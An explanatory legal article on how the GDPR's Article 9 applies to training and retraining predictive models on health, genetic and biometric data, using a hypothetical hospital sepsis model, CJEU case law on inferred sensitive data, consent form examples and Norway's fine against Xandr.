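# Consent and other legal bases for training predictive models on health, genetic and biometric data

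## Sensitive data, predictive models and the two legal tests

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 9 bans the use of some kinds of personal data, known as special-category data, unless one of ten listed exceptions applies. Special-category data are health data, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation.

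A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in old cases to estimate something unknown about a new one, such as whether a patient will fall ill or whether a scan shows a tumour. Building one requires records about many people, and in medicine those records are nearly always special-category data. The GDPR's ban on processing such data covers this work. Article 4(2) lists collection, structuring, storage, alteration, consultation, combination and erasure as examples of processing. The organisation that decides why the data is used, and the essential means of using it, is the controller. It needs a valid ground before it starts, and that ground must remain valid for as long as it keeps retraining the model.

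### How a predictive model uses personal data

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group holds the records of 200,000 patients. It works with a software company to train a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. The group retrains the model every three months.

The group first copies any data that might help from its record system, such as temperatures, heart rates, blood results, drugs, ages, earlier diagnoses and nurses' notes. Engineers call each such item a feature. The cases must then be labelled, because the model can only learn from those whose outcome somebody has marked. Doctors read old charts and record who developed sepsis, or a script looks up the discharge codes. Both collection and labelling use patient data before training begins. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which unites the EU's data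 protection authorities, takes the same view of research data. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted in April 2026 as a draft for public consultation, list sorting and labelling among the operations that can accompany a research project.

Training itself is arithmetic. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

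p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

The weights start at arbitrary values. A computer runs through the records, say 160,000 of them, compares p with the label each time and shifts the weights a little so that the error shrinks. It repeats this until further passes bring no improvement. A neural network has far more weights and a more elaborate formula, but it learns in much the same way. At the end the team has a set of numbers that can run without the records. (Whether those numbers can still count as personal data is a question of its own.)

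The team held back the other 40,000 records for validation. It runs the model on them and compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. This does not change the model's weights, but it does use a record from each of those 40,000 people. Once the model is in use, the system takes a current patient's readings, calculates a risk score and writes it into that patient's chart. To monitor the model, staff compare the scores with later outcomes and check whether the alarm works as well for older patients or for women as it does for everyone else.

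A model fitted to last year's patients slowly loses accuracy as laboratories buy new equipment, doctors change their prescribing and a different population moves into the area. So every three months the group adds new records to the old ones and retrains the model. The group has to store the old records between rounds, and storage also counts as processing.

Every stage uses personal data, but for different purposes. A patient's predictive score is used in that patient's care, while retraining the model is meant to benefit future patients. A legal basis that covers the care does not automatically cover the training.

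### A legal basis and an Article 9 exception

Anyone who uses special-category data must pass two tests under the GDPR. Article 6 requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, sensitive or not, and offers six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. Article 9(2) also requires that one of its own exceptions apply. According to recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, the general rules on lawful processing apply "in addition to the specific requirements" for sensitive data. Controllers who train models on health records sometimes document their Article 6 basis carefully but overlook the need for an Article 9 exception.

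This matters most for legitimate interest, the legal basis that a private company turns to first. It lets a controller process data without asking for consent, on conditions that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out in a 2023 case about Facebook. FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, the entry in the case-law database of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, reproduces them. The controller must have told people what interest it pursues and must use only the data strictly necessary for it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh the controller's. Developing a better sepsis alarm could well meet these conditions. The EDPB accepts scientific research as a legitimate interest even when a company does it for profit, and allows it to be given heavy weight when the interests are balanced.

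None of that lifts the ban in Article 9. Its exceptions do not include legitimate interests, or any other ground that lets a controller weigh its own interests against a patient's. The CJEU interprets the exceptions strictly, as it repeated in *Case C-474/24* (2026), so a controller cannot stretch one to fit. The EDPB likewise concludes that a controller relying on legitimate interest for medical research must also find an exception in Article 9(2). A public hospital may be unable to rely on legitimate interest in the first place, because public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks.

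Six of the ten exceptions can matter for training a model:

- Article 9(2)(a): the person has given explicit consent, meaning consent by an express statement, for specified purposes.
- Article 9(2)(e): the person has manifestly made the data public.
- Article 9(2)(g): a law allows the use for reasons of substantial public interest.
- Article 9(2)(h): diagnosis, care or the running of health services makes it necessary, under a law or a contract with a health professional.
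- Article 9(2)(i): a law allows it for public health, including the safety of medicines and medical devices.
- Article 9(2)(j): a law allows it for scientific research, statistics or public archives, with safeguards.

The other four concern employment and social security, vital interests, the members of certain non-profit bodies, and legal claims. They rarely fit training a model. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises these four and the ones above.

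Three of the six, (g), (i) and (j), each need a basis in EU or national law. The EDPB expects the controller to show that this law covers the planned use and that it has put in place the protective measures the law requires. Article 9(2)(h) fits the use of a finished model in a hospital well, since a score at the bedside helps to diagnose the patient whose data was entered. It fits training less well. A hospital can argue that building the alarm is part of managing its services, but it would have to satisfy a strict reading of the word "necessary".

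A controller may rely on one ground for its legal basis and a different one for its exception. In an example from the EDPB, a private institute studies young adults' social media profiles. Its legal basis is legitimate interest, and its exception for the health data in the profiles is that the users actively chose to make the data public. A controller that relies on consent for both tests can ask for it once, but that consent must meet the stricter standard of explicit consent.

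Article 9(4) lets Member States keep or introduce further conditions, including limitations, for genetic, biometric and health data, but not for the other special categories. The EDPB stresses that these conditions can bind a controller whatever its legal basis. Even consent may not be enough, because Article 9(2)(a) allows EU or national law to provide that a person cannot lift the ban on processing by agreeing to it. A hospital group with sites in two countries may therefore find that the same plan for a model is lawful in one country but must meet further conditions in the other, so it has to check both countries' health and research laws as well as the GDPR.

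### Health, genetic and biometric data

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of care, which reveal information about that person's health status. Recital 35 extends this to past, current and future health, and lists "disease risk" as an example alongside disability, medical history and treatment. Information counts whatever its source, so a reading from a device is health data just as a doctor's note is. Recital 35 also includes the details a clinic records when it registers a patient and any number it assigns to identify the patient for health purposes, so the column of patient numbers in the sepsis dataset is health data too.

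Article 4(13) defines genetic data as data relating to inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health, typically from the analysis of a biological sample. The EDPB mentions a complete genome sequence and certain markers unique to the individual. Because the definition includes acquired characteristics, it can cover mutations that arise later in life, for instance in a tumour.

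Biometric data have a narrower definition. Article 4(14) covers personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the unique identification of that person. Article 9 adds a condition about purpose by banning the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". It sets no such condition for health or genetic data.

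A photograph of a face is not automatically special-category data, even if a viewer can recognise the person. Under Recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when specific technical means process them to identify or authenticate a person. Software does this, for example, when it measures the face and turns it into a template for comparison with other templates.

Suppose the hospital group keeps a portrait in each patient's file so that nurses can check that they have the right person. Looking at the portrait is not biometric processing. If the group installs cameras at the ward door that match faces to files, it is processing biometric data to identify people and needs an Article 9 exception for that. If it trains a model to detect jaundice from the same portraits, it isn't identifying anyone, but the project still falls under Article 9 because yellow skin reveals something about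 health. A developer who establishes that a dataset contains no biometric data therefore still has to check whether it reveals anything about health.

### Data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly

So far, the sensitive fact has been contained in the record or image itself. Often, it has to be inferred from other data. The Court of Justice has addressed such inferences in several judgments since 2022, each of which bears on what data a developer may feed into a model.

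The CJEU's *Case C-184/20* (2022), known as *OT*, came from Lithuania, where people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and the declarations appeared online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* recounts that the applicant was sanctioned for not filing a declaration. A spouse's name is ordinary personal data, but it usually reveals the spouse's sex, from which a reader can infer the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that data fall under Article 9 when comparison or deduction of this kind can reveal a sensitive fact, as Pinsent Masons' *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data* summarises.

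A year later, the CJEU decided *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had objected to the way Meta collected data about Facebook users from other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. Visiting a website about a disease, or ordering something there, can reveal information about the user's health. The Court held that collecting, linking and using such data counts as processing special-category data if this can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else. It also held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

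The CJEU's *Case C-21/23* (2024), *ND v DR*, went furthest. A German pharmacist trading as Lindenapotheke had been selling pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon's marketplace since 2017. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and the details of the product. A rival pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The defence had a reasonable argument that, without a prescription, nobody knows whether the buyer is the patient, since the medicine might be for someone else or for future use.

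The Court rejected this argument because an order connects a medicine and its therapeutic uses with an identifiable person, which can reveal something about health. It is enough that the medicine is intended for the customer with "a certain degree of probability". The Court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the seller wants to learn about anyone's health. If the medicine is for someone else whom the seller could identify, for instance from a different delivery address, the data may reveal that person's health instead.

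The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) names explicit consent as one possible way for a seller to go on trading and the healthcare exception in Article 9(2)(h) as another. According to the Court's press release, which does not bind the Court, the seller must ask customers for explicit consent. Someone who has read only the press release might therefore think consent is the only option.

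On 14 July 2026, the CJEU limited what counts as health data. Four athletes had objected to Austrian rules under which anti-doping bodies publish the names of people they have sanctioned, with the infringement and the length of the ban. The Court held that the fact of an infringement and a ban is not, in principle, health data. Naming the prohibited substance found in an athlete's body is generally not enough either. The substance's name does count as health data when, combined with other information about the athlete, it allows a conclusion about their health, for example where the athlete takes the substance for a medical condition but never applied for permission.

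This seems to conflict with the pharmacy case, where a product and a name were enough. The explanation is probably that people mostly buy medicine because they or someone close to them are unwell, whereas athletes usually take banned substances to win. Under these judgments, weak evidence is enough, but the data must still suggest something about a person's state of health.

### Features, proxies and predictions

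The sepsis model's input features come from medical records about identifiable patients, and nearly all of them are health data by definition, with no deduction needed. A column that isn't sensitive in isolation, such as the day of the week on which a patient arrived, is treated the same way because it is processed in one block with the rest. Notes on family history also reveal facts about relatives who may never have been patients of the group, and the judgments in *Meta* and *ND v DR* cover those relatives too.

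A proxy is a feature that stands in for another one. Suppose the hospital deletes the column for ethnic origin but keeps country of birth and the patient's interpreter language. A reader could often deduce the patient's ethnic origin from those two, in which case they can count as data revealing ethnic origin under *OT*. The model can also encode the same connection in its weights. Deleting a column may be sensible for other reasons, but it does not show that the dataset no longer reveals the information in that column.

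Outside hospitals, whether training data is sensitive depends largely on how clearly it works as a proxy for health. A supermarket might want to predict diabetes from loyalty-card purchases, and the judges in *ND v DR* mentioned loyalty programmes as a way to tie a purchase to a person. Glucose test strips on a named customer's card point to diabetes about as clearly as a medicine order does. Sugar-free biscuits are a faint signal, and on their own they probably reveal no more than the athlete's ban did. But a model is useful because it combines hundreds of faint signals into a strong one, which is a fair description of "collation or deduction" in the Court's test.

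Predictions come under Article 9 more easily than the inputs do. A sepsis score concerns a named patient's future health, and recital 35 expressly lists disease risk. The supermarket's output, "72% likely to be diabetic", can also qualify even though it is a guess and may be wrong, because *ND v DR* requires neither certainty nor accuracy. That judgment concerned orders for medicine, so applying it to a model's output is an inference, but a small one. The EDPB makes the same inference in its research guidelines, which treat sensitive information that a controller infers from other data as special-category data.

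Many lawyers think the Court has gone too far. If a spouse's name and an order for cough syrup are both sensitive data, it is hard to think of a detailed dataset that contains none. After *OT*, Mondaq's *Scope of special category personal data* warned that many more activities might have to meet the strict requirements of Article 9, especially consent. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* finds it difficult to separate ordinary data from sensitive data when the second can be inferred from the first. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* points out that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had reached the opposite conclusion in the pharmacy case.

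Machine learning strengthens this complaint because what a model can deduce from large amounts of everyday data, such as a million shopping lists, changes every year. If data are sensitive whenever they are "capable of revealing" a sensitive fact, the category grows as models improve, and a dataset that was not sensitive when it was collected may become so by the time a model is retrained on it. The Court has not settled how much skill or outside knowledge the deduction may require.

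The Court justifies its broad reading by the need for protection. If controllers could avoid Article 9 by collecting data that only hints at sensitive facts, the ban would protect hardly anyone, least of all from the companies best at inferring those facts. The July 2026 judgment also shows that the category has limits, which national courts must determine case by case. The broad definition has survived politically so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that is still under negotiation. The final version of the proposal no longer included a change to the definition of special-category data, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*. It did, however, propose changes to the rules on using sensitive data to train AI.

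The objection has force for the supermarket, which cannot be confident whether its training data are special-category data. It has very little force for the hospital group, because records of blood pressure and antibiotics would be special-category data even on the narrowest reading proposed, and a future judgment on spouses or cough syrup is unlikely to change that.

### Who answers for the sepsis model

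The controller must meet both tests, so it matters whether that is the hospital group, the software company or both. This depends on what each of them decides in practice, even if the contract labels their roles differently.

In the simplest arrangement, the group is the controller. It decided to predict sepsis, chose the patients and features to include, and determines how long the records stay in the training set. The company writes the code and runs the servers on the group's documented instructions, which makes it a processor, a separate body that handles data on a controller's behalf. The EDPB notes that a processor may decide practical matters, such as the choice of software, without becoming a controller. The company's work therefore relies on the group's legal basis and Article 9 exception, and the company needs no separate ones.

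If the company helps to draft the protocol that fixes the project's purpose and essential means, it and the other parties drafting it may all be joint controllers, even if only one of them ever handles the data. Joint controllers must set out in an agreement who is responsible for what. They can rely on different legal bases, though in most projects the same one will work for all of them. Patients can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, or claim compensation from any of them, however they have divided the work.

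The group might replace names with codes and give the company only this pseudonymised data, which nobody can tie to a person without the key that the group keeps. This is a useful safeguard, but it does not decide who the controller is. The EDPB gives the example of clinical trials, where the sponsor mostly handles coded data but is still a controller because it shapes the trial protocol. Paying for a project or advising on it is not enough to make anyone a controller.

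If the sepsis model follows the simple arrangement, the group is the controller, the company is its processor, and the company's instructions include the quarterly retraining. Problems are most likely to arise with the company's next product. If the company keeps a copy of the 200,000 records to improve a version that it sells to other hospitals, it is using them for its own purpose. It therefore becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis and its own Article 9 exception. If the group never authorised the copy, the company has also broken the GDPR by acting outside its instructions.

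## Obtaining explicit consent to train a model

Of the six exceptions that can matter for training a model, explicit consent is the only one that a controller can create by asking for it. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The data subject is the person the data are about, here the patient. Article 9(2)(a) also requires the consent to be explicit. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove the consent, and the patient must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. If any of these conditions is not met, the hospital group has been training its sepsis model without an exception.

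The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain the conditions for consent to the use of any kind of personal data. The EDPB's draft research guidelines of 2026 adapt these conditions to scientific research. Neither text has consent rules specific to model training, so a developer has to apply the general ones.

### When a patient can choose freely

A patient consents freely if they can refuse, or later withdraw, without detriment. In the EDPB's view, receiving health care does not in itself affect a person's capacity to consent, but if an illness severely impairs that capacity, the controller should not rely on the person's consent. The EDPB gives the example of an institute studying people with a neurological disease. The institute asks a patients' organisation for advice, learns that most people with the disease can decide for themselves, and leaves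 out those who cannot.

Sepsis often causes confusion, and doctors sedate some of the sickest patients, so the patients whose records would be most useful for training the model may be unable to consent on the day they fall ill. The group could ask for consent before a planned admission or after recovery. Some national laws also let a relative or guardian consent for a research participant who has lost capacity.

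Dependence can undermine a patient's consent even when their mind is clear. The EDPB mentions prisoners, pupils and unemployed people, and advises controllers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt about the balance of power. Recital 43 specifically names public authorities, which can include a public hospital. *Guidelines 05/2020* still allow them to rely on consent in some cases. For example, a municipality may ask residents for consent to email them about roadworks, because nobody who declines loses a service. A public hospital can make the same argument if refusing has no effect on care. Consent is harder to justify for the group's own staff. If the group wanted to train a model on nurses' occupational health records, it would be asking as their employer, and the EDPB accepts employees' consent only in exceptional circumstances, where neither agreeing nor refusing has any adverse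 consequence.

Article 7(4) concerns providers who make a service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need. The group can treat a patient without training a model on their record, so it cannot make treatment conditional on consent to training. The EDPB allows a single consent for clinical research in which care and research are interrelated and both need the data. Otherwise, the research needs separate consent. An unwilling patient's option of going to another hospital does not make consent freely given, because the EDPB does not accept a choice that depends on what a different provider offers.

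A less obvious penalty would be to switch off the sepsis alarm for patients who refuse, even though it can score patients whose old records were never in its training set. *Guidelines 05/2020* describe a lifestyle app that asks for movement data it can work without, and then works only partly once a user withdraws consent. The EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company must delete the movement data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that downgrades care for people who withdraw could invalidate the consent of everyone who signed on those terms.

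People can still consent freely when they are paid to take part. The EDPB says that compensation for lost wages would normally be harmless, but that a sum making up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to distort their choice. Patients lose no working time when a project only reuses existing records, so a large payment would be hard to explain as compensation.

### What the patient agrees to

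Consent must be specific to a purpose. *Guidelines 05/2020* quote the EU authorities' earlier guidance that descriptions such as "future research" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague. "Developing AI" would probably be too vague as well. "Training and updating a program that warns staff of sepsis in hospital patients" is specific.

One consent can cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so the group does not need separate tick boxes for copying, labelling, training, validation and quarterly retraining of the sepsis model. It does need separate consent for a new purpose, such as predicting how long patients will stay so that managers can plan staffing. *Guidelines 05/2020* gives the example of a cable network that has subscribers' consent to use their viewing habits to suggest films, and must ask again before it lets other companies use those habits for advertising.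 Patients must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. Researchers who do not yet know their exact purposes can use broad or dynamic consent, which have their own conditions.

A well-drafted purpose also limits what the group may collect, because consent does not justify collecting data that the purpose does not need. For example, if religion plays no part in predicting sepsis, the group may not include a patient's religion in the dataset, even with the patient's consent.

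For consent to be informed, the patient must know at least who the controller is, the purpose of each operation, what kinds of data the controller will use, and that they can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the controller must also explain any solely automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries without adequate protection. The EDPB expects the form to name every controller that will rely on the consent. It does not require the form to name processors, but the privacy notice that patients receive must list them individually or by category. The sepsis form could therefore legally leave out the software company as long as the company acts only on the group's instructions. Naming it is still wise, since patients may care more about a private company's involvement than about anything else on the form.

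A patient does not need to see the formula for logistic regression, but the EDPB adds that some contexts call for more than the minimum information. Patients would find it hard to guess that the group will use their records again each time it retrains the model, or that what the model has learned can remain after the records are deleted. Someone who knows neither fact does not really understand what they are agreeing to.

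A consent request must use language that is clear to an average person. *Guidelines 05/2020* suggest that a company could check this by asking panels of customers what they understood from a draft, then revising it until they understand it. A hospital could do the same with former patients and keep the results as evidence.

### How the patient agrees and how the group proves it

An unambiguous indication of wishes requires a deliberate act, so silence does not count, and neither does a box that the controller ticked in advance. A waiting-room poster announcing that the group will use everyone's records unless they object may give patients useful information, but they do not consent by failing to object. A signature accepting the hospital's general terms also cannot serve as consent to training.

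Explicit consent also needs an express statement. The EDPB contrasts "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" with "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which only records that the person knows about the processing. A signature on paper is the obvious method, but an electronic form, an email or a recorded phone call can also work. In an example from *Guidelines 05/2020* that is close to the sepsis project, a hospital needs dental records for a research programme. It telephones patients who have volunteered to be on a list of candidates and records each one agreeing to the use of their data for that project. A controller that wants more certainty can ask for confirmation in two steps, such as an emailed "I agree" followed by a code sent to the patient's phone.

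The controller bears the burden of proving consent for as long as the processing lasts. It should be able to show when and how each person consented and what information they saw. A general assurance that the website was working properly is not enough. For a model that the group retrains every quarter, this means linking each record in the training set to a dated consent and to the version of the form that the patient read. The group can then check every record before each run and leave out those without valid consent. It should keep no more data than it needs to prove consent.

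Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and free of charge. Under *Guidelines 05/2020*, a festival cannot take consent with one click on its ticket site but accept withdrawals only by phone during business hours. If patients consent through the hospital's online portal, they must be able to withdraw there too. If the withdrawal mechanism is defective, the whole consent procedure is in breach, even if no patient tries to withdraw.

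### Consent to a study and consent to data use

A signed consent form for a medical study may not cover data protection, though hospitals often assume it does. Consent to take part in a study protects a person's dignity and physical integrity, and research ethics or another law may require it regardless of what the GDPR allows. Under the GDPR, consent is a legal ground for using data. The EDPB warns that consent to take part in a study does not always meet the GDPR's conditions, especially the requirement that consent to the use of special-category data be explicit.

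Suppose the group tests its alarm in a study that takes an extra blood sample from each patient. It needs the patient's agreement to the blood draw and the study's other procedures. It also needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for using the data. If a national research law supplies the exception, the patient must still agree to take part, but that agreement is not the ground for using the data, and the consent form should explain what the ground is. EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a factsheet on the draft guidelines, advises researchers to make this distinction clear in their forms.

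One form can ask patients both to take part in a study and to let their data be used for training. The EDPB thinks a shared form may be preferable because it keeps the information concise, as long as patients can clearly tell the two requests apart. For the sepsis study, the form could first describe the blood sample and ask "Do you agree to take part in this study?", with its own yes and no options. It would then describe the training data under a separate heading and ask whether the patient consents to their use. A patient could join the study and keep their record out of the training set, unless the study cannot work without it. The EDPB says a separate form may be necessary for particularly complex or sensitive projects, which could include training a model on whole medical histories.

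### A consent item for the sepsis model

The following item, in a hypothetical hospital's admission papers, fails on almost every condition:

> ☑ By registering as a patient, I acknowledge that the hospital and its partners may use my data to improve care through technologies such as AI, for as long as necessary. If I disagree, some services may be unavailable. I can withdraw by writing to the legal department, which will remove all my data.

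| Wording | Defect |
|---|---|
| The ticked box | The patient does nothing to agree, so the consent is not unambiguous. |
| "By registering as a patient" | One act both admits the patient and agrees to the data use. |
| "I acknowledge" | The patient notes a fact but does not consent to anything, so the consent is not explicit. |
| "the hospital and its partners" | Patients cannot tell which other organisations would rely on their consent. |
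| "my data" | The item does not state what kinds of data the hospital will use. |
| "to improve care through technologies such as AI" | The purpose could cover any model, and the item does not mention retraining. |
| "for as long as necessary" | Patients learn nothing about how long the hospital keeps the data. This breaches the separate duty to inform them, though it may not invalidate the consent by itself. |
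| "some services may be unavailable" | Refusal has a price, so the consent is not free. |
| "by writing to the legal department" | Withdrawing takes a letter, while "consenting" took no effort at all. |
| "will remove all my data" | This is untrue. The hospital keeps the patient's chart for care, and existing models have already learned from the data. |

A sound item is longer but still fits on one page:

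> Using your health record to train a sepsis alarm
>
> Example Hospitals would like to use your health record to train and test a computer program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. We would use your age, diagnoses, drugs, temperature, heart rate, blood results and nurses' notes. We would replace your name with a code.
>
> Example Software Ltd builds the program for us. It may use your data only on our instructions, and not for its own products.
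>
> We retrain the program every three months. We would use your data each time until 31 December 2031 and then delete the training copy.
>
> Your care will be the same, and staff will use the alarm for you, whether you say yes or no.
>
> You can withdraw at any time, free of charge, on this page of the patient portal. We will then delete the training copy and leave your data out of every later version. We cannot undo past training, so the current version will still reflect your data until we replace it. We will keep your ordinary medical record for your care.
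>
> ☐ Yes, I consent to Example Hospitals using my health data to train, test and retrain the sepsis alarm as described above.
>
> ☐ No, I do not consent.

The item works only if its statements are true. The promise about later versions holds only if the group trains each one afresh from the remaining records. If engineers instead adjust the old weights, traces of a withdrawn record may carry over, and the form would have to say so. The sentence about Example Software bars the company from using these records for its own product. To allow that, the group needs a separate question that names the company as a controller and describes the product.

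The item omits the data protection officer's contact details. These can go in a linked privacy notice because, under *Guidelines 05/2020*, consent can be informed without every detail that Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to provide somewhere. The controller's identity and the purpose should stay on the page, because if they were behind a link, the group would struggle to prove that any patient had read them before agreeing.

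### Relying on consent that someone else collected

Many developers get records from a hospital, an app or a data broker rather than from the people themselves, along with an assurance that everyone consented. On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, fined the advertising company Xandr for relying on this kind of consent. Norway is not an EU member but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area.

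The data came from Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. Grindr sold advertising space through real-time bidding, in which software auctions the space on a user's screen within a fraction of a second and sends bidders information about the user. Xandr acted on both the selling and the buying side. The authority found that Xandr had processed at least the fact that people used Grindr, along with their advertising IDs and IP addresses, and that these were data about sexual orientation. Xandr therefore needed explicit consent.

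Xandr had not asked users for consent itself and relied on the consent Grindr had collected, which was invalid. In an earlier decision, which JD Supra summarises, the authority found that users had to accept Grindr's entire privacy policy to use the app, that Grindr did not ask them separately about sharing their data for advertising, and that it informed them poorly about the sharing. Grindr challenged its own fine of NOK 65 million and lost in the Oslo District Court in 2024 and again in the Borgarting Court of Appeal in October 2025, as Digital Policy Alert records.

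Xandr argued that it followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for consent. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the 54-page decision, reports that this defence failed because Xandr made its own decisions about the data, profited from them, and could not transfer its legal duties by contract. The Norwegian authority treated Xandr as a joint controller. Its summary, which the EDPB published as *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), states that "accountability cannot be outsourced". Each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own processing.

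The fine was NOK 92 million, given as about €8.5 million in the decision and €8.6 million in the summary. It covers conduct between July 2018 and April 2020, before Microsoft bought Xandr in 2022. Microsoft said that the breaches might predate its purchase and that it was reviewing the decision, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Norveç, kişisel verileri izinsiz paylaşan Microsoft'un reklam platformu Xandr'e para cezası verdi* (2026). The authority also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its use of the Grindr data after learning of the investigation.

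Xandr had three weeks to appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board, according to *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million for allegedly misusing Grindr user* (Chen, 2026). No public report of an appeal had appeared by early December. In *Privacy win* (2026), the privacy group noyb, which brought the complaint with the Norwegian Consumer Council, calls the decision a valuable precedent for similar cases.

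The decision concerns advertising and does not bind authorities in other countries, but its reasoning applies easily to a company that buys health records to train a model. Such a company is a controller in its own right, so it bears the burden of proof under Article 7. A seller's contractual promise might let the company recover its losses, but it cannot make the patients' consent valid.

Before training, the buyer should read the form that patients saw, check a sample of the consent records, and find out how it will learn of withdrawals. The form must cover training the buyer's model. Under *Guidelines 05/2020*, it should also name the buyer if the buyer relies on the original consent, although the EDPB's draft lets several controllers share a broad consent to research in certain cases. A 2021 form in which patients agreed that "selected partners" could use their data for "product improvement"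 would neither cover the training nor name the buyer.

### When consent is the wrong choice

A controller should ask for consent only if it will respect a refusal. Suppose the group writes to all its former patients asking for consent, but its lawyers have already decided to rely on a national research law to use the records of those who refuse. The law might well permit that use if the group had relied on it openly from the start. But a patient who ticked "no" would reasonably believe that their record was excluded from the project. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that a controller relies on consent when it relies on another legal basis.

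*Guidelines 05/2020* are less clear about what a controller may do after someone withdraws consent. They rule out swapping consent for another legal basis, for example when a company turns to legitimate interest after finding problems with its consent. But they also say that a controller cannot "silently migrate" to another basis and must notify people of any change, which suggests that an announced change may sometimes be possible. The safest way to satisfy both statements is to settle the basis for each purpose before collecting the data. If a patient withdraws from training, the group can still keep the patient's chart for care, because care was always a separate purpose with its own basis. It should not count on finding a new basis for the training.

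If the group intends to rely on a research law, it should tell patients so and explain any right to object. It may still ask for their agreement as an extra safeguard, which the EDPB expressly allows, but it has to make clear that this agreement is not its legal basis. It should also explain what happens if a patient declines, and it would do better not to ask if declining would have no effect.

Consent is also a poor choice for a project that would fail if people withdrew their consent. *Guidelines 05/2020* acknowledge that withdrawals can undermine research that needs identifiable data, but find no exemption for research from the duty to act on them. Consent also works badly for old records, because many of the group's 200,000 patients will have moved or will not reply. Silence is not consent, so the group would have to leave these patients' records out, which would change the data the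 model learns from.

The EDPB's draft presents explicit consent as an option for researchers who find no EU or national law that permits their use of special-category data. The sepsis project could seek consent from people with a planned admission, who have time to read the form and answer before they fall ill. The group should first look for a law that allows training on the records it already holds.

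## Keeping consent valid when the model is retrained

A patient who ticks "yes" on the sepsis form consents once to a use that runs until the end of 2031. The program is retrained every three months, so someone who signs in December 2026 agrees to about twenty rounds of training. In that time the group may start using data that the form does not mention, make the program predict a second disease, offer the alarm to other hospitals, or pass to a new owner. The patient's consent still covers only the purpose on the form, so it gives the group no Article 9 exception for training that serves a different purpose.

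Purpose drift occurs when a project gradually moves away from the purpose patients agreed to, without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose doctors notice that a sepsis alarm also picks up patients with heart failure, so engineers relabel the old cases and retrain the model to warn of any sudden decline. A year later, managers use its scores to decide who gets the next intensive-care bed. Each step looks like a modest improvement, but the consent form never mentioned rationing beds. To catch this drift, the project team has to compare each planned change with the form the patients signed, because a comparison with the previous step will nearly always make the change look harmless.

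### Scheduled retraining and continuous learning

The sepsis model is retrained on a schedule, and its weights stay fixed between versions. Before each round of retraining, someone can list what has changed since the last one, check the list against the consent form and record the decision.

After a few years, patients will have signed different versions of the consent form. If the group adds chest X-rays in 2028 and asks everyone for consent again, some will agree, some will refuse and many will not answer. The X-rays of patients who refuse or do not answer must stay out of the training data, but their blood results can stay in under the old consent. The training script can apply these limits as long as each record is linked to the form the patient signed.

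Some programs instead learn continuously, adjusting their weights as cases arrive, perhaps after every patient, with no fixed version and no pause for review. The GDPR has no separate rule for them. Each adjustment uses somebody's data, so that person's consent must cover it at that moment, and only software can check this fast enough. Before a case reaches the learning step, the system would have to look up the patient's consent and block any kind of data the consent form doesn't cover. The engineers would also need to fix in advance what the program may predict, so that a change of purpose requires a human decision.

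A hospital can get most of the benefit of continuous learning by queuing new cases and updating the model once a week, which restores the chance for staff to check before each update. Whether the model learns continuously or weekly, the consent form has to describe how it is actually updated. For example, "We retrain the program every three months" would be untrue if the program learned every night.

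### Broad consent to an area of research

Researchers often cannot say at the outset exactly what they will do with the data. Recital 33 of the GDPR therefore allows people to give broad consent, which covers certain areas of scientific research, provided that the research keeps to recognised ethical standards. Under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, the controller may be less specific about the purpose if it gives people more control and information afterwards.

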